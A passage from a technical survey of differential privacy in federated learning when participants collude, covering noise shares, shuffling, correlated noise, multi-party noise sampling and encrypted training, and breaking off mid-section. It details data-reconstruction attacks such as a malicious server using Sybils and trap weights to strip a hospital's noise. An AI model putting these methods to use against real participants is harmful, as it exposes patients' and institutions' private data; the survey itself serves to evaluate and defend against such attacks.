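These calculations apply only if the noise is known to be Gaussian. If a project publishes only ρ = 0.5, a reader can use the conversion in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026), which holds for any method with that ρ. At a 1% false positive rate, the upper limit on the chance of identifying a participant then rises from about 9% to 15%.

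Kulynych and colleagues use the 2020 US census, whose state-level data has ε = 10.6, to show how much the choice of calculation can matter. Under a standard analysis, an attacker's chance of inferring a personal attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points. Under their own analysis, the increase is at most 52 points, and it is below 0.001 points for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

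### Attackers who know everything except one record

Balle and colleagues also tested an attacker much like an N-1 coalition. This "informed adversary" knows the training method, the finished model, and every training record except one, and tries to reconstruct that one. The target was a single image rather than a participant's whole dataset.

For simple models such as logistic regression, the attacker can solve an equation for the missing record. For neural networks, the attacker trains thousands of models, each with a different known image in place of the missing one. They then train another network to predict that image from the model's weights, and apply it to the real model to estimate the missing image.

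Without added noise, the attack worked well on small networks. On handwritten digits, the reconstructions had an average squared error per pixel of 0.0089, compared with 0.0232 for the most similar image the attacker already had. On small colour photographs, the figures were 0.0049 and 0.0291. The attack still worked when the network was trained on the target image and 50,000 other photographs.

The attack failed when the attacker didn't know the model's starting weights. This would offer little protection in collaborative learning, because participants who join from the first round receive those weights.

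When Balle and colleagues trained the digit models with clipping and noise, even a large ε (weak privacy) stopped the attack, and accuracy hardly fell. With strong privacy settings, the attack produced realistic digits that looked nothing like the missing one.

This attacker sees only the finished model, whereas colluding participants also see the model after every round. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) studies an attacker who sees the noisy gradient from every training step. In this version of the N-1 attack, images take the place of participants. The attacker subtracts the clipped gradients of all the known images, then searches for an image that matches what remains over all the steps.

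At large values of ε, the extra information made the attack far more accurate than one that used only the finished model. But the attack began to work well only when ε was between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 for photographs, values at which the standard formulas give no useful limit.

The attacker in this test knew only the image's size and the range of its pixel values, so ε = 50 may not be safe against attackers who know more. Hayes and colleagues also consider attackers who have a shortlist of candidate images and only have to pick the right one. They derive a tighter limit on these attackers' success and build an attack that nearly reaches it. They also find that reconstruction rates can differ greatly between training runs with the same ε, so a project should publish its noise multiplier and number of rounds as well as ε.

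The standard proof assumes that the attacker sees the noisy result of every step. The proof may therefore overstate the leak to an outsider who sees only the finished model. Colluding participants see every step, so they have at least as much information as the proof assumes.

### When colluders know who took part

Many published values of ε are low because the server picks participants secretly and at random. An attacker who doesn't know whether someone was in a round has more trouble finding traces of their data. Capano and colleagues attribute this benefit, called privacy amplification, to that uncertainty. In an N-1 attack, the colluders can remove the uncertainty by comparing which rounds they were in.

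McMahan and colleagues give an example with a million users, about 1,000 of them selected per round, and z = 1. After 1,000 rounds, they calculate ε = 1.28 at a δ of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Each user takes part once on average. If the attacker knows which round that was, the privacy loss from that round is ρ = 0.5, and the conversion formula gives ε of about 6. For a user who took part three times, it gives about 11.

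It is unlikely that 999,999 out of a million users would collude, but a project with ten hospitals should account for the possibility that nine of them do. To calculate the tenth hospital's protection in that case, the project should ignore privacy amplification from client sampling and count the rounds in which that hospital took part.

The hospital's privacy loss grows only in the rounds it joins. Suppose the server randomly selects four of the ten hospitals for each of 100 rounds, with z = 10. A hospital that takes part 40 times has ρ = 0.2 and ε of about 3.2, compared with 5.3 if it joined every round. Since a hospital could be selected more than 40 times by chance, the project needs to cap the number of rounds per hospital to guarantee a particular ε in advance.

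### Protecting a record or a whole participant

The differential privacy advertised for many systems applies to individual records. These systems clip the gradient of each training example instead of each participant's whole update, so the noise hides the effect of one example. This guarantee is much weaker for a participant with many examples.

Bun and Steinke prove that a guarantee of ρ for one record becomes k²ρ for a group of k records, and that Gaussian noise can reach this limit. Take a record-level guarantee of ρ = 0.005, or ε of about 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵:

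| Records held by the participant | ρ for the whole participant | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 98 |

A hospital with thousands of scans would have essentially no guarantee for its dataset as a whole.

Text has the same problem, because every word a person types can count as a separate training example. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) notes that one user may contribute thousands of examples. It reports that Google's first launched language model with a formal user-level guarantee had ρ = 0.81. Giving a user with 1,000 examples the same ρ by protecting each example separately would take 1,000 times as much noise as protecting one example. McMahan and colleagues reject this kind of conversion because it requires too much noise, and clip each user's whole update instead.

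Participant-level privacy limits all the attacks in the paper by Melis and colleagues. They point out that record-level privacy limits membership inference but doesn't prevent an attacker from inferring a property shared by a group of records. For example, it might hide whether one patient was in a hospital's data but still let an attacker learn that most of the hospital's patients had cancer. Xiang and colleagues raise a similar concern about specialised hospitals, where patients' records resemble one another and noise meant to hide a single record can't hide the overall pattern.

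Record-level privacy is still useful against colluding participants if the noise comes from someone they can't influence. It may be enough for a hospital that mainly wants to protect individual patients and doesn't mind its partners learning what kinds of patients it treats. The hospital should also check what counts as a record, since one patient may have dozens of scans.

If a participant is a phone with one user, protecting the participant usually protects that person. Protecting a hospital also protects what it contributes about each patient, but it doesn't protect copies of the same records at other hospitals. If one of those hospitals is colluding, the attackers already have its copy.

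### What colluders can still learn

Differential privacy limits how much the honest participant's involvement adds to what the colluders can learn. It doesn't hide facts they could have learned anyway. As Melis and colleagues note, any useful model reveals something about the population its training data came from. If nine hospitals find that smokers respond badly to a drug, they can reasonably expect the tenth hospital's smokers to respond badly too, even if the tenth never joins.

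This also affects the starting chance p in the reconstruction formulas. Balle and colleagues define the attacker's prior as the uncertainty that remains after the attacker has seen all the other data. Nine hospitals in a city with a flu outbreak may be able to guess the tenth hospital's admissions quite accurately. Setting p to a stranger's chance of guessing correctly would make the protection look stronger than it is.

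Finally, the colluders must not know the noise, so the server that generates it must not collude with them. A predictable random number generator would also let them remove the noise. If the participants supply the noise in small shares instead, the colluders can subtract their own shares, and Capano and colleagues note that a single share does not satisfy differential privacy on its own.

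## Noise shares and what is left when the others collude

If participants don't trust the server's operator to add noise, they have to add it themselves before sending their updates. One option is local noise, where each participant adds enough to protect itself whatever the others do. But with 100 participants, the sum then contains 100 times the variance that an honest server would have added, so the standard deviation is ten times as large.

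If secure aggregation hides individual updates from everyone, only their sum needs the full amount of noise, and each participant can supply a small share of it. Capano and colleagues describe this as the dominant way to combine noise with cryptography in federated learning, and mention Google's next-word predictions for Gboard as a large deployment.

### How large a share is

Boenisch and colleagues use the following rule for a round with n participants, clipping bound C and noise multiplier z:

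variance of each share = z²C² / (n − 1)

The variances of independent noise terms add, so any n-1 shares have a combined variance of z²C², the same as the noise an honest server would have added. The rule divides by n-1 rather than n because a participant who receives the result can subtract its own share, and the remaining shares must still protect everyone else.

In the earlier example with three hospitals, C was 3 and z was 10, so the server's noise had a standard deviation of 30. If the hospitals supply the noise themselves, each share has a standard deviation of about 21. Suppose the third hospital's clipped update is (−0.73, 2.91) and its noise is (17, 25), so it sends (16.27, 27.91). If the other two send (13, −18) and (−28, 8), the sum is (1.27, 17.91). The other two subtract what they sent and get (16.27, 27.91), which is the third hospital's update with only its own noise added.

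### How the protection collapses

With three hospitals, the remaining noise is still about 70% as large as planned. With 100 participants and z = 1, each share has a standard deviation of about 0.1C. A single curious participant doesn't know the other 99 shares, whose variances add up to C². The earlier formulas for Gaussian noise then give ρ = 0.5 for one round, and ε of about 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

If 99 participants collude, they can subtract 99 shares. The honest participant's own share has a variance of C²/99, so

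ρ = C² / (2C²/99) = 49.5

ε = 49.5 + 2√(49.5 · ln 100,000) ≈ 97

The factor of about 200 that ε = 5.3 allows becomes about 10⁴² at 97, which is no real limit.

Suppose an attacker must decide whether a participant sent a particular update of length C or only zeros, and both are equally likely. The attacker would be wrong about 31% of the time with the full noise, but only about once in three million attempts with one share of it left.

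Larger rounds make the collapse worse, because each participant adds less noise:

| Participants in the round | Standard deviation of one share | ε if all the others collude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71C | 7.8 |
| 10 | 0.33C | 19 |
| 100 | 0.10C | 97 |
| 1,000 | 0.03C | 651 |

These figures are for one round with z = 1 and a planned ε of 5.3. More noise per round doesn't help if the project uses it to train for longer. With z = 10 and 100 rounds, the planned ε is again 5.3, and with 100 participants it again rises to 97.

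Colluders can do this without breaking any rules, by adding their noise shares as agreed, recording them and subtracting them later. Proofs of correct noise therefore help no more than proofs of correct updates, as Boenisch and colleagues note. Malicious colluders can leave out their noise, which also weakens the finished model's privacy against anyone else who studies it.

A smaller coalition weakens the privacy guarantee less. In the calculations for Lotto, colluders who made up 40% of each round's participants and withheld their noise raised ε from 6 to 11.8.

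### Larger shares to allow for colluders

Participants can plan for collusion by adding more noise each. Heikkilä, Lagerspetz and colleagues (2017), in *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data*, prove how much they need if up to T of them collude or drop out:

variance of each share ≥ σ² / (n − T − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise that an honest server would add. The extra 1 is for the participant trying to learn from the result, who can remove its own noise without help, and T is the number of other participants helping it.

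In an N-1 attack, one participant studies the result and the other n-2 colluders help. Setting T = n-2 makes the denominator 1, so each participant has to add the full σ² locally to be protected against all the others, which is as much noise as they would add without splitting it.

Capano and colleagues give the rule as σ²/(n − t), where t counts every colluder, including the one who studies the result. At t = n − 1, this also gives σ². A project should check which count a paper uses, because ten hospitals that want protection against nine colluders need T = 8 in the first formula and t = 9 in this one.

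With 100 participants, planning for 50 colluders makes the standard deviation of the total noise about 1.4 times what an honest server would add. Planning for 90 makes it 3.2 times, and planning for 99 makes it ten times. The extra noise is therefore fairly small when planning for half the participants to collude, but rises steeply with the last few colluders. Even so, Capano and colleagues found that most systems that add noise to gradients in federated learning do not account for collusion.

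Dropouts count against the same allowance as colluders, because a participant who disconnects contributes no noise. If ten hospitals want to tolerate three colluders and two dropouts, they divide σ² by 5 instead of 7 under Capano and colleagues' rule.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) proposes another way to add less noise. Each pair of participants uses a shared secret to generate related noise that cancels when the server combines the updates, and each participant also adds some independent noise. Colluders can remove any noise whose secret they know, but not the noise that two honest participants share. The guarantee covers coalitions of fewer than half the participants. If only one participant is honest, the colluders know all of its shared secrets, so only its independent noise is left. The variance of that noise shrinks as the number of participants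 grows, as it does with ordinary shares.

### Shuffling the messages

Another way to reduce the noise is to hide who sent each message. Participants add a little noise to their messages and send them to a shuffler, a separate party that passes them on to the data collector in random order. The collector can't tell which message came from whom, so each one needs less noise.

A shuffler does much the same job as Chaum's mix and is also vulnerable to the original N-1 attack. The colluders tell the collector which messages they sent, and the collector removes them. The remaining message must be the honest participant's, and only that participant's own noise protects it. *Improving Utility and Security of the Shuffler-based Differential Privacy* (2019) considered a server that colludes with the other users and noted that it was unclear how much the privacy guarantee would weaken.

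*Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2026) describes collusion as shrinking the set of messages that hides each honest participant's message. If k of n participants collude, the honest ones have only the protection that shuffling n − k messages would provide. With n − 1 colluders, only one honest message remains, so shuffling adds no protection.

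In an example repeated from earlier work, 10% of 600,000 users collude and ε rises from 1 to 7.2. This probably exaggerates the effect of losing a tenth of the users, since 540,000 messages should hide one message almost as well as 600,000. A more likely explanation for the increase is that the formula for the benefit of shuffling stops applying below a certain number of users, which leaves only the guarantee from each user's own noise.

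Murakami and colleagues also explain why no protocol that only shuffles can avoid the problem. Shuffling alone doesn't provide differential privacy, so the participants have to add noise, and colluders can always remove the messages they sent.

*Scalable and Differentially Private Distributed Aggregation in the Shuffled Model* (Ghazi, Pagh and Velingker, 2019) uses shuffling to compute a sum. Each participant splits its number into random pieces that add up to it, and the shuffler mixes everyone's pieces together. Each participant adds noise with probability q = 10 · ln(1/δ)/n, so most add none. Those who do add noise each add enough to protect the whole sum.

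With 1,000 participants and δ = 10⁻⁵, each participant's chance q of adding noise is about 11.5%, so about 115 of them add it. The protection fails if no honest participant adds noise. The proof shows that the chance of this is at most e^(−q · h), where h is the number of honest participants. This limit is about 1 in 100,000 with 900 colluders (h = 100) and about 89% with 999 (h = 1).

Ghazi and colleagues claim protection only against coalitions of up to 90% of the participants. If all but one participant collude, the honest one has about an 88% chance of adding no noise. In that case, the colluders could set aside their own pieces and add up the rest to get the honest participant's number, apart from a small rounding error.

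Papers on shuffling don't always make such limits clear. In *Distributed Differentially Private Data Analytics via Secure Sketching*, Burkhardt, Keller and colleagues (2024) note that the standard definition assumes every participant is honest. A protocol in which one participant adds all the noise would satisfy it, even though that participant could remove the noise. They know of no proposed protocol that works like this. Their own definition states how many corrupt participants the guarantee tolerates and lets the attacker see the messages those participants sent. A hospital worried about an N-1 attack needs this number to be n-1.

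### Reconstructing data through one share of noise

Boenisch and colleagues tested whether a malicious server could reconstruct data from an update with only one share of noise. In a single round, the attack works like this:

1. The server selects the target and fills the other n-1 places with its own Sybils.
2. It sends out a model with "trap weights" in the first layer, which make each neuron respond to only a few training examples.
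3. The target computes its update, clips it and adds its share of the noise. The Sybils send zeros and add no noise.
4. Secure aggregation reveals the sum, which is the target's noisy update.
5. The server divides each neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient, which gives a noisy version of the input.

For a batch of 100 examples, the trap weights made up to 70 of the layer's 1,000 neurons isolate the same example, each with different noise. The server groups similar reconstructions and averages each group. Averaging 70 copies with independent noise would cut the noise to about an eighth.

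The Sybils are essential to this attack. A server can isolate the target's update without any colluders by sending altered models to the other participants, but those participants are honest and still add their noise, so the sum would contain the full amount of noise.

The main tests used small colour photographs from the CIFAR10 data set and film reviews from IMDB. Further tests used handwritten digits from MNIST, larger photographs from ImageNet, and two collections of emails and text messages for training spam filters. Rounds had 10, 100 or 1,000 participants, and the target used batches of 10, 20 or 100 examples.

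One experiment measured how much other honest participants help. Each round had 50 participants with 20 examples each, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 were Sybils:

| Honest participants, including the target | Share of the target's examples individually recoverable | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 0.015 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.012 |
| 5 | 63.3% | 0.010 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.008 |
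| 20 | 25% | 0.008 |
| 30 | 13.3% | 0.007 |
| 40 | 0% | 0.007 |

The first row is the N-1 attack. The paper's text gives 95% for this case, but the table gives 86.7%. The appendix reports roughly 95% for handwritten digits, so the number in the text may come from that test. For the larger photographs, the share was about 59%.

"Individually recoverable" means that the server can separate an example from the others, though the result may still be very noisy. The share falls as more honest participants join because their examples overlap with the target's.

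The server can often recover text despite a small amount of noise, because it matches each noisy result to the closest word vector in the model's list. The attack could still recover film reviews with noise added. With stronger noise, it recovered fewer words, and its success fell faster on text messages than on emails.

Most of the photograph examples used z = 0.1 and rounds of 100. That is very little noise even if nobody colludes, giving ε of about 98 for a single round. With z = 1, the target would have ten times as much noise left, and the pictures would be much harder to recognise. Reconstructing a picture is also harder than the yes-or-no test described earlier, because the attacker has to estimate thousands of values, each with its own noise. The guarantee certainly collapses when the others collude, but how much data an attacker could reconstruct depends on the noise level and the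 model.

### Why some examples leak more than others

Some reconstructions were much clearer than others, although the noise was equally strong everywhere. Boenisch and colleagues trace this to the size of the gradient. Examples that the model gets badly wrong usually produce large gradients that stand out from the noise, while the noise easily hides the small gradients from examples the model already handles well. A hospital's unusual cases may therefore be more exposed than its typical ones.

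Clipping doesn't remove this difference, because participants clip a layer's gradient as a whole rather than each neuron's part of it. Suppose C = 1 and the layer has 1,000 neurons. If they all contribute equally, each neuron's part has a norm of at most about 0.03. If a single neuron accounts for nearly the whole gradient, its part can have a norm close to 1, which makes the signal about 30 times stronger for the same noise.

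A malicious server can create this imbalance on purpose. Boenisch and colleagues gave the model an extra output class that never occurs in the data and connected it strongly to only 100 of the layer's 1,000 neurons. The model then wrongly assigned the target's examples to that class, which produced large gradients at those 100 neurons. Connecting the class to all 1,000 neurons gave less clear reconstructions, because clipping then reduced every neuron's gradient.

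Full local noise still gives its stated guarantee in this situation, because the proof covers every update with a norm of at most C, including one that a single neuron dominates.

### Trusting the server or adding full noise

Boenisch and colleagues conclude that participants who want a strong guarantee should either trust the server or add full local noise. Because local noise makes the model less accurate, they recommend joining only if a trusted server runs the training. They note that people usually can't control the software on their devices, so a phone user may not be able to add more noise or refuse to take part.

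A trusted server would prevent the Sybil attack, because in that attack the server supplies the Sybils. It would not protect one hospital from nine others that collude, because the nine can still subtract their own updates and noise shares from the average. Protecting the tenth hospital without full local noise would require noise from the server or from another source that the nine can't see or control.

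## Noise that the colluders cannot subtract

Colluders can subtract a noise term only if they know its value. With ordinary noise shares, they know every share except the honest participant's. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to add noise that nobody knows.

Capano and colleagues classify these methods by how much noise each draw contains and who makes the draw. Some protocols add up many partial shares of noise, while others draw the full amount that differential privacy requires and add it once to the sum. Each participant can draw noise alone, one server can draw it for everybody, or several parties can draw it together in a cryptographic computation. Noise is "oblivious" if the parties who receive the result don't know the value of the noise.

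The simplest option is for one semi-trusted server to draw the full noise and send it, encrypted, to the servers that add up the updates. The semi-trusted server may have access to the noise or the noisy result, but not both. Capano and colleagues estimate that this makes a federated round about 10% slower. Nine colluding hospitals can't subtract the noise without help from the semi-trusted server, so the tenth hospital has to trust that server.

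### Choosing between two masked noise terms

Byrd and colleagues designed their protocol specifically against n-1 attacks. Participants supply each other's noise, and nobody can read the noise they receive. For each weight in the model:

1. Each participant draws two small noise terms for every other participant and adds the same secret mask to both.
2. The server shuffles and re-randomises each pair before forwarding it.
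3. The recipient secretly picks one term from each pair and adds it to its own weight.
4. Each participant subtracts all the masks it used from its own weight. The masks cancel in the sum, but the noise stays.

The participants also use the pairwise masks of secure aggregation, so the server can't read their individual messages.

Suppose the third hospital wants to protect the value −1. The first hospital draws the noise terms 4 and −2, adds the mask 40 to each and sends 44 and 38. The second draws 1 and −6, adds the mask 75 to each and sends 76 and 69. The third picks 38 from the first and 76 from the second, so its value becomes −1 + 38 + 76 = 113. The first two hospitals subtract their masks, 40 and 75, from their own values. The masks then cancel in the sum, which leaves −2 + 1 = −1 as the noise on the third hospital's value.

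The third hospital doesn't know what noise it added. The other two know all four terms but not which ones the third hospital picked, so as far as they can tell, the noise could be 5, −2, −1 or −8. The third hospital also supplies noise to the other two in the same way, which adds uncertainty.

### The test with 99 colluders

Byrd and colleagues tested the protocol on census data, with a simple model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each of 100 simulated participants trained on 200 records. In each of 1,000 runs, 99 participants pooled their information to estimate the weights of the remaining one.

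Here, r² is the share of the variation in the true weights that the colluders' estimates account for. When participants added their own noise in the ordinary way, r² was 0.894, so the estimates were close to the true weights. Against the new protocol, the colluders tried subtracting no noise, one candidate from each pair at random, the difference between the two, or their mean. None of these gave an r² above 0.164.

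Although the test's ε of 0.0005 looks extremely strict, the colluders could still estimate the weights under the ordinary protocol because the noise was meant to hide only one of a participant's 200 records in an average over 100 participants. Hiding a participant's whole contribution from the other 99 at the same ε could take up to 200 × 100 = 20,000 times as much noise.

### How much the noise really grows

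The noise left after the attack has a standard deviation √(n-1) times larger than in earlier protocols, not n-1 times larger as Byrd and colleagues say. Their formula adds up the average sizes of n-1 noise terms as if none of them cancelled, but the terms are independent and partly cancel. With 99 terms, the factor is about 10 instead of 99.

The experiment supports the smaller factor. If an estimate is the true weight plus independent noise, then

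r² = variance of the weights / (variance of the weights + variance of the noise)

By this formula, a fall from 0.894 to 0.164 means that the noise's standard deviation grew about 6.6 times. If it had grown 99 times, r² would have fallen to about 0.001. The observed growth is also below 10, probably because the colluders know both candidates in each pair and can subtract their mean. This removes half the variance on average, which reduces the expected factor to about 7.

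Most of this extra noise is in the colluders' own updates. The server has re-randomised the terms they sent each other, so they can't tell which terms they used and can't remove the noise. This protection works only if the server stays honest.

If the server joins the coalition, it can reveal how it shuffled the terms. The colluders still don't know which candidates the honest participant picked, and they can't fully determine the noise it supplied to them. They can learn the difference between the two terms in a pair, because both carry the same mask, which cancels when they subtract one from the other. Each source of uncertainty leaves about half the variance of one ordinary noise term. Together they protect the honest participant about as well as the noise it would have added itself in the ordinary protocol, so r² would probably return to around 0.89.

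Byrd and colleagues acknowledge that defending against an extreme Sybil attack, in which the server controls the other participants, would require a secure shuffle. They did not implement one, although they state in their abstract that the protocol protects against Sybil attacks.

### Why a poor estimate is not a guarantee

The experiment measures how well four strategies estimate the weights, but differential privacy has to limit every strategy, including those that only try to tell two possible updates apart. Colluders who know both candidates in every pair can rule out any update that is inconsistent with every combination of those candidates.

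With 99 colluders, the honest participant's choices have 2⁹⁹ possible combinations, but a handful of those choices determines most of the noise on its update. The protocol builds its noise from gamma-distributed pieces, and with 100 participants nearly all of these are close to zero. Of the 198 candidates that the honest participant receives, only about seven are larger than a tenth of the planned noise scale. Malicious colluders could even make the choice meaningless by sending two equal terms.

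Capano and colleagues accept that two candidates per sender are enough even against n-1 colluders. This seems too strong. The test shows that the protocol makes the weights much harder to estimate while the server is honest, but it doesn't establish an ε for the honest participant.

The protocol also assumes that nobody drops out. If a participant disconnects after the others have added its masked terms, its masks remain in the sum. Byrd and colleagues leave this problem to future work and recommend the protocol for institutions rather than phones. The amount of data is another obstacle, since with 100 participants, each has to receive 198 numbers for every weight. Capano and colleagues found this kind of selection only in systems that add noise to trained weights, not in any that add it to the gradient at every step.

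### Noise that cancels between participants

Participants can also hide their individual messages with strong noise that mostly cancels in the sum. In DECOR, the decentralized method by Allouah and colleagues, participant i sends a model based on

uᵢ + (sum of vᵢⱼ over its neighbours j) + gᵢ

Here uᵢ is its clipped gradient. The term vᵢⱼ is noise that i and j generate from a shared secret, with opposite signs, so that vᵢⱼ = −vⱼᵢ. The last term, gᵢ, is a smaller amount of noise that only i knows. Adding everyone's messages cancels the shared noise, so the only noise left is the small independent terms.

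Each shared term protects a participant only if the neighbour at the other end is honest too. Allouah and colleagues prove the following limit on the privacy loss in one step when q of n participants collude:

ρ ≤ 2C² · [ 1 / ((n − q)σ²) + (1 − 1/(n − q)) / (σ² + aτ²) ]

σ² is the variance of the independent noise and τ² that of each shared term. The number a measures how well connected the honest participants are in the worst case, after the colluders have been removed from the network. Strong shared noise makes the second fraction very small, provided the honest participants are still connected.

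When q = n-1, the second fraction disappears and the limit becomes 2C²/σ². This limit doesn't depend on the shared noise, so increasing that noise doesn't help. Allouah and colleagues treat full collusion as equivalent to the local setting, where each participant has to protect itself alone.

In a sparse network, far fewer colluders can have the same effect. In a ring, a participant's two neighbours can subtract all of its shared noise, and the formula then gives the same limit, 2C²/σ², regardless of the ring's size. Allouah and colleagues tested rings of 16 participants, but only against an outside eavesdropper.

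*CAPE* is a similar scheme for research groups that pool medical data. Imtiaz, Mohammadi and Sarwate (2019), in *Distributed Differentially Private Computation of Functions with Correlated Noise*, use secure aggregation to create the cancelling noise:

1. Each of n participants draws a noise value with variance τ².
2. Secure aggregation reveals the total of these values to everyone.
3. Each participant subtracts 1/n of the total from its own value, so that the adjusted values add up to zero.
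4. Each participant adds its adjusted value to its result, along with independent noise of variance τ²/n.

Every message then carries noise of variance τ², but only the independent noise affects the sum. The privacy theorem holds if fewer than a third of the participants collude, or at most three out of ten hospitals.

If nine of the ten collude, they can subtract their own draws from the announced total to find the tenth hospital's draw. They can then calculate that draw's adjusted value and remove it. Only the independent noise remains, with a tenth of the intended variance, so the tenth hospital is no better protected than with an ordinary noise share.

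### Planning correlated noise for more colluders

A project can decide in advance how many colluders its correlated noise should withstand. Vithana, Cadambe and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Privacy Mechanisms for Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation*, work out the best mix of shared and independent Gaussian noise for up to c colluding participants, who may also collude with the server. If nobody drops out, the average squared error of the estimated mean is of the order

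d / (n(n − c))

where d is the number of values in each participant's vector. Without colluders, this is d/n², the same order as with a trusted server. At c = n-1 it is d/n, which is no better than independent local noise.

Their example has ten participants with five values each and ε = 2. The error is 0.199 with no colluders and 0.248 with two, compared with 1.988 for local noise. The formula matches these figures exactly if it includes the noise variance. With that included, it gives an error of about 0.99 for eight colluders and 1.99 for nine, so protecting against a ninth colluder doubles the error.

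The table compares this approach with DECOR for ten participants. The DECOR figures are for one step in which everyone is connected, the shared noise is very strong and the project has planned for no colluders. DECOR's independent noise stays fixed, so its privacy gets worse, while Vithana and colleagues keep ε fixed at 2, so accuracy gets worse instead.

| Colluders out of ten | ε in DECOR at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Error with Vithana and colleagues' noise |
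|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 13 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.99 |

Correlated noise is therefore most useful when many participants stay honest. It can also handle dropouts in a single round of messages, but some of the shared noise then does not cancel. In Vithana and colleagues' example, allowing for two dropouts as well as two colluders raises the error from 0.248 to 1.488.

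### Drawing noise inside an encrypted computation

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. They can use it to generate noise that none of them ever sees:

1. Each party secretly supplies random bits. The protocol combines them so that each resulting bit is 1 if an odd number of parties supplied a 1, and 0 otherwise.
2. The parties turn these bits into Gaussian noise while everything remains encrypted. One common method takes two random numbers u and v between 0 and 1 and computes √(−2 ln u) · cos(2πv).
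3. They scale the noise to standard deviation zC and add it to the encrypted sum of the updates.
4. They decrypt only the noisy sum.

The nine colluding hospitals can choose their bits however they like, but the tenth hospital's random bit still makes each result equally likely to be 0 or 1. The nine can subtract their own updates from the noisy sum, but not the noise. The tenth hospital gets the same protection as if an honest server had added the noise.

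One draw of noise can protect every hospital at once because none of them knows its value. In the earlier three-hospital example, where C = 3 and z = 10, the total noise would have a standard deviation of 30. If each hospital instead added enough noise to protect itself from the others, the standard deviation of the total would be about 52 with three hospitals and about 95 with ten.

This protection requires a protocol that stays secure when all but one of the computing parties collude. Many faster protocols are secure only with an honest majority. The hospitals must also take part in the computation themselves or trust at least one of the parties that do. If they hand the work to two outside servers, for example, those servers must not collude with each other.

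### What joint noise costs to run

Capano and colleagues timed the sampling of noise over a simulated long-distance network:

| Protocol | Colluders tolerated | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise | Discrete Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir, semi-honest | 1 of 3 | 6.2 s | 18.6 s | 233 s |
| Shamir, malicious | 1 of 3 | 7.4 s | 18.8 s | 262 s |
| Mascot, malicious | 1 of 2 | 34.9 s | 107 s | 1,638 s |

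Only Mascot tolerates collusion by all but one party, and it took almost six times as long as the Shamir protocols to generate Gaussian noise. The test used only two parties, so the timings don't show how Mascot would perform with ten hospitals. On a local network, sampling was about ten times faster.

Discrete noise suits encrypted arithmetic because it consists of whole numbers, but sampling it is slow. The usual methods draw values until one is acceptable, and the number of draws can reveal something about the noise. An encrypted version therefore has to make a fixed number of draws every time, even if the first value is acceptable.

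Capano and colleagues also timed a federated training step with 100 participants and a model of about 90,000 weights on a local network. The step took 0.25 seconds when participants added their own noise shares and 3.11 seconds with jointly sampled noise. They consider this impractical for federated learning.

That judgement seems too harsh for a small group of institutions. An extra three seconds per round adds about five minutes over 100 rounds, which a hospital could easily accept. Large models are a more serious problem. If sampling time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a billion weights would need almost nine hours of sampling per round, and protection against all the other participants would probably take even longer.

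Malicious colluders may also be able to see the noisy sum first and then stop the protocol, because protocols that tolerate n-1 colluders generally can't guarantee that everyone receives the result. If the honest hospital agrees to repeat the round with fresh noise, the colluders get a second noisy view of the same update. The hospital should count every attempt towards its privacy budget, including failed ones.

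### Why independent noise costs more

If everyone adds independent noise, the error in the total grows with √n, whereas if a trusted server adds noise once, the error stays constant. Burkhardt and colleagues list the same gap for estimating how often each value occurs in a dataset. Capano and colleagues give the example of Google's system for collecting statistics with local noise, which failed to detect a signal shared by a million users despite billions of reports.

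Better ways of adding local noise can't remove this gap. In 2008, Amos Beimel, Kobbi Nissim and Eran Omri proved a lower bound of about √n on the error of a private sum when participants exchange only a few rounds of messages. In 2012, T-H. Hubert Chan, Elaine Shi and Dawn Song extended the bound to any number of rounds and messages if participants communicate only through an untrusted server.

Suppose that 10,000 people each toss a coin to get a 0 or a 1, and the server wants to know the total. With ε = 1, even an attacker with unlimited computing power can be at most about 73% sure of any one person's bit after seeing all the messages. The bits also remain independent, because each person's messages depend only on their own bit and what the server has sent them. The uncertainties about the 10,000 bits therefore combine to leave the true total uncertain by a standard deviation of at least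 44, however the server estimates it. A trusted server could provide the same ε by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4.

Cryptography avoids this lower bound by protecting only against attackers with limited computing power. When two participants use public keys to agree on a secret number, an attacker with unlimited computing power could work out the number from their messages, and the lower bound still applies to that attacker. A real attacker can't do the calculation in a reasonable time, so the participants can keep their updates encrypted until the protocol has added them together with one draw of noise.

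The resulting guarantee is called computational differential privacy. Capano and colleagues explain that its δ increases by the chance of breaking the cryptography, which is negligible at typical security settings such as 2⁻¹²⁸. However, someone could store the encrypted messages and find a way to break them years later. Local noise avoids this risk because the exact update never leaves the participant.

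## Encrypted training and protected hardware

Colluders need to see a total before they can subtract their own updates from it. In the systems described so far, they get one after every round, with or without noise, because the participants need the new model. A group can instead keep the model encrypted throughout training, so that nobody sees a total until the group releases an output.

### Splitting the decryption key

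Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *POSEIDON* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) uses it to train neural networks among N parties, of whom up to N-1 may collude.

All parties encrypt with the same public key, but each holds only a share of the matching secret key, and decryption requires every share. In a simplified version with whole numbers that wrap around at 100, three hospitals hold the key shares 3, 5 and 9, and the encrypted value is the pair (87, 7). Each hospital multiplies the 7 by its share, which gives 21, 35 and 63. Adding these to 87 gives 206, which wraps around to 6, the original value. The first two hospitals alone get 43, and the original value could still be any number from 0 to 99. In the real scheme, each hospital also adds a small random error to its contribution. Without that error, the other two could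 divide the third hospital's 63 by 7 and learn its share.

Training then works like this:

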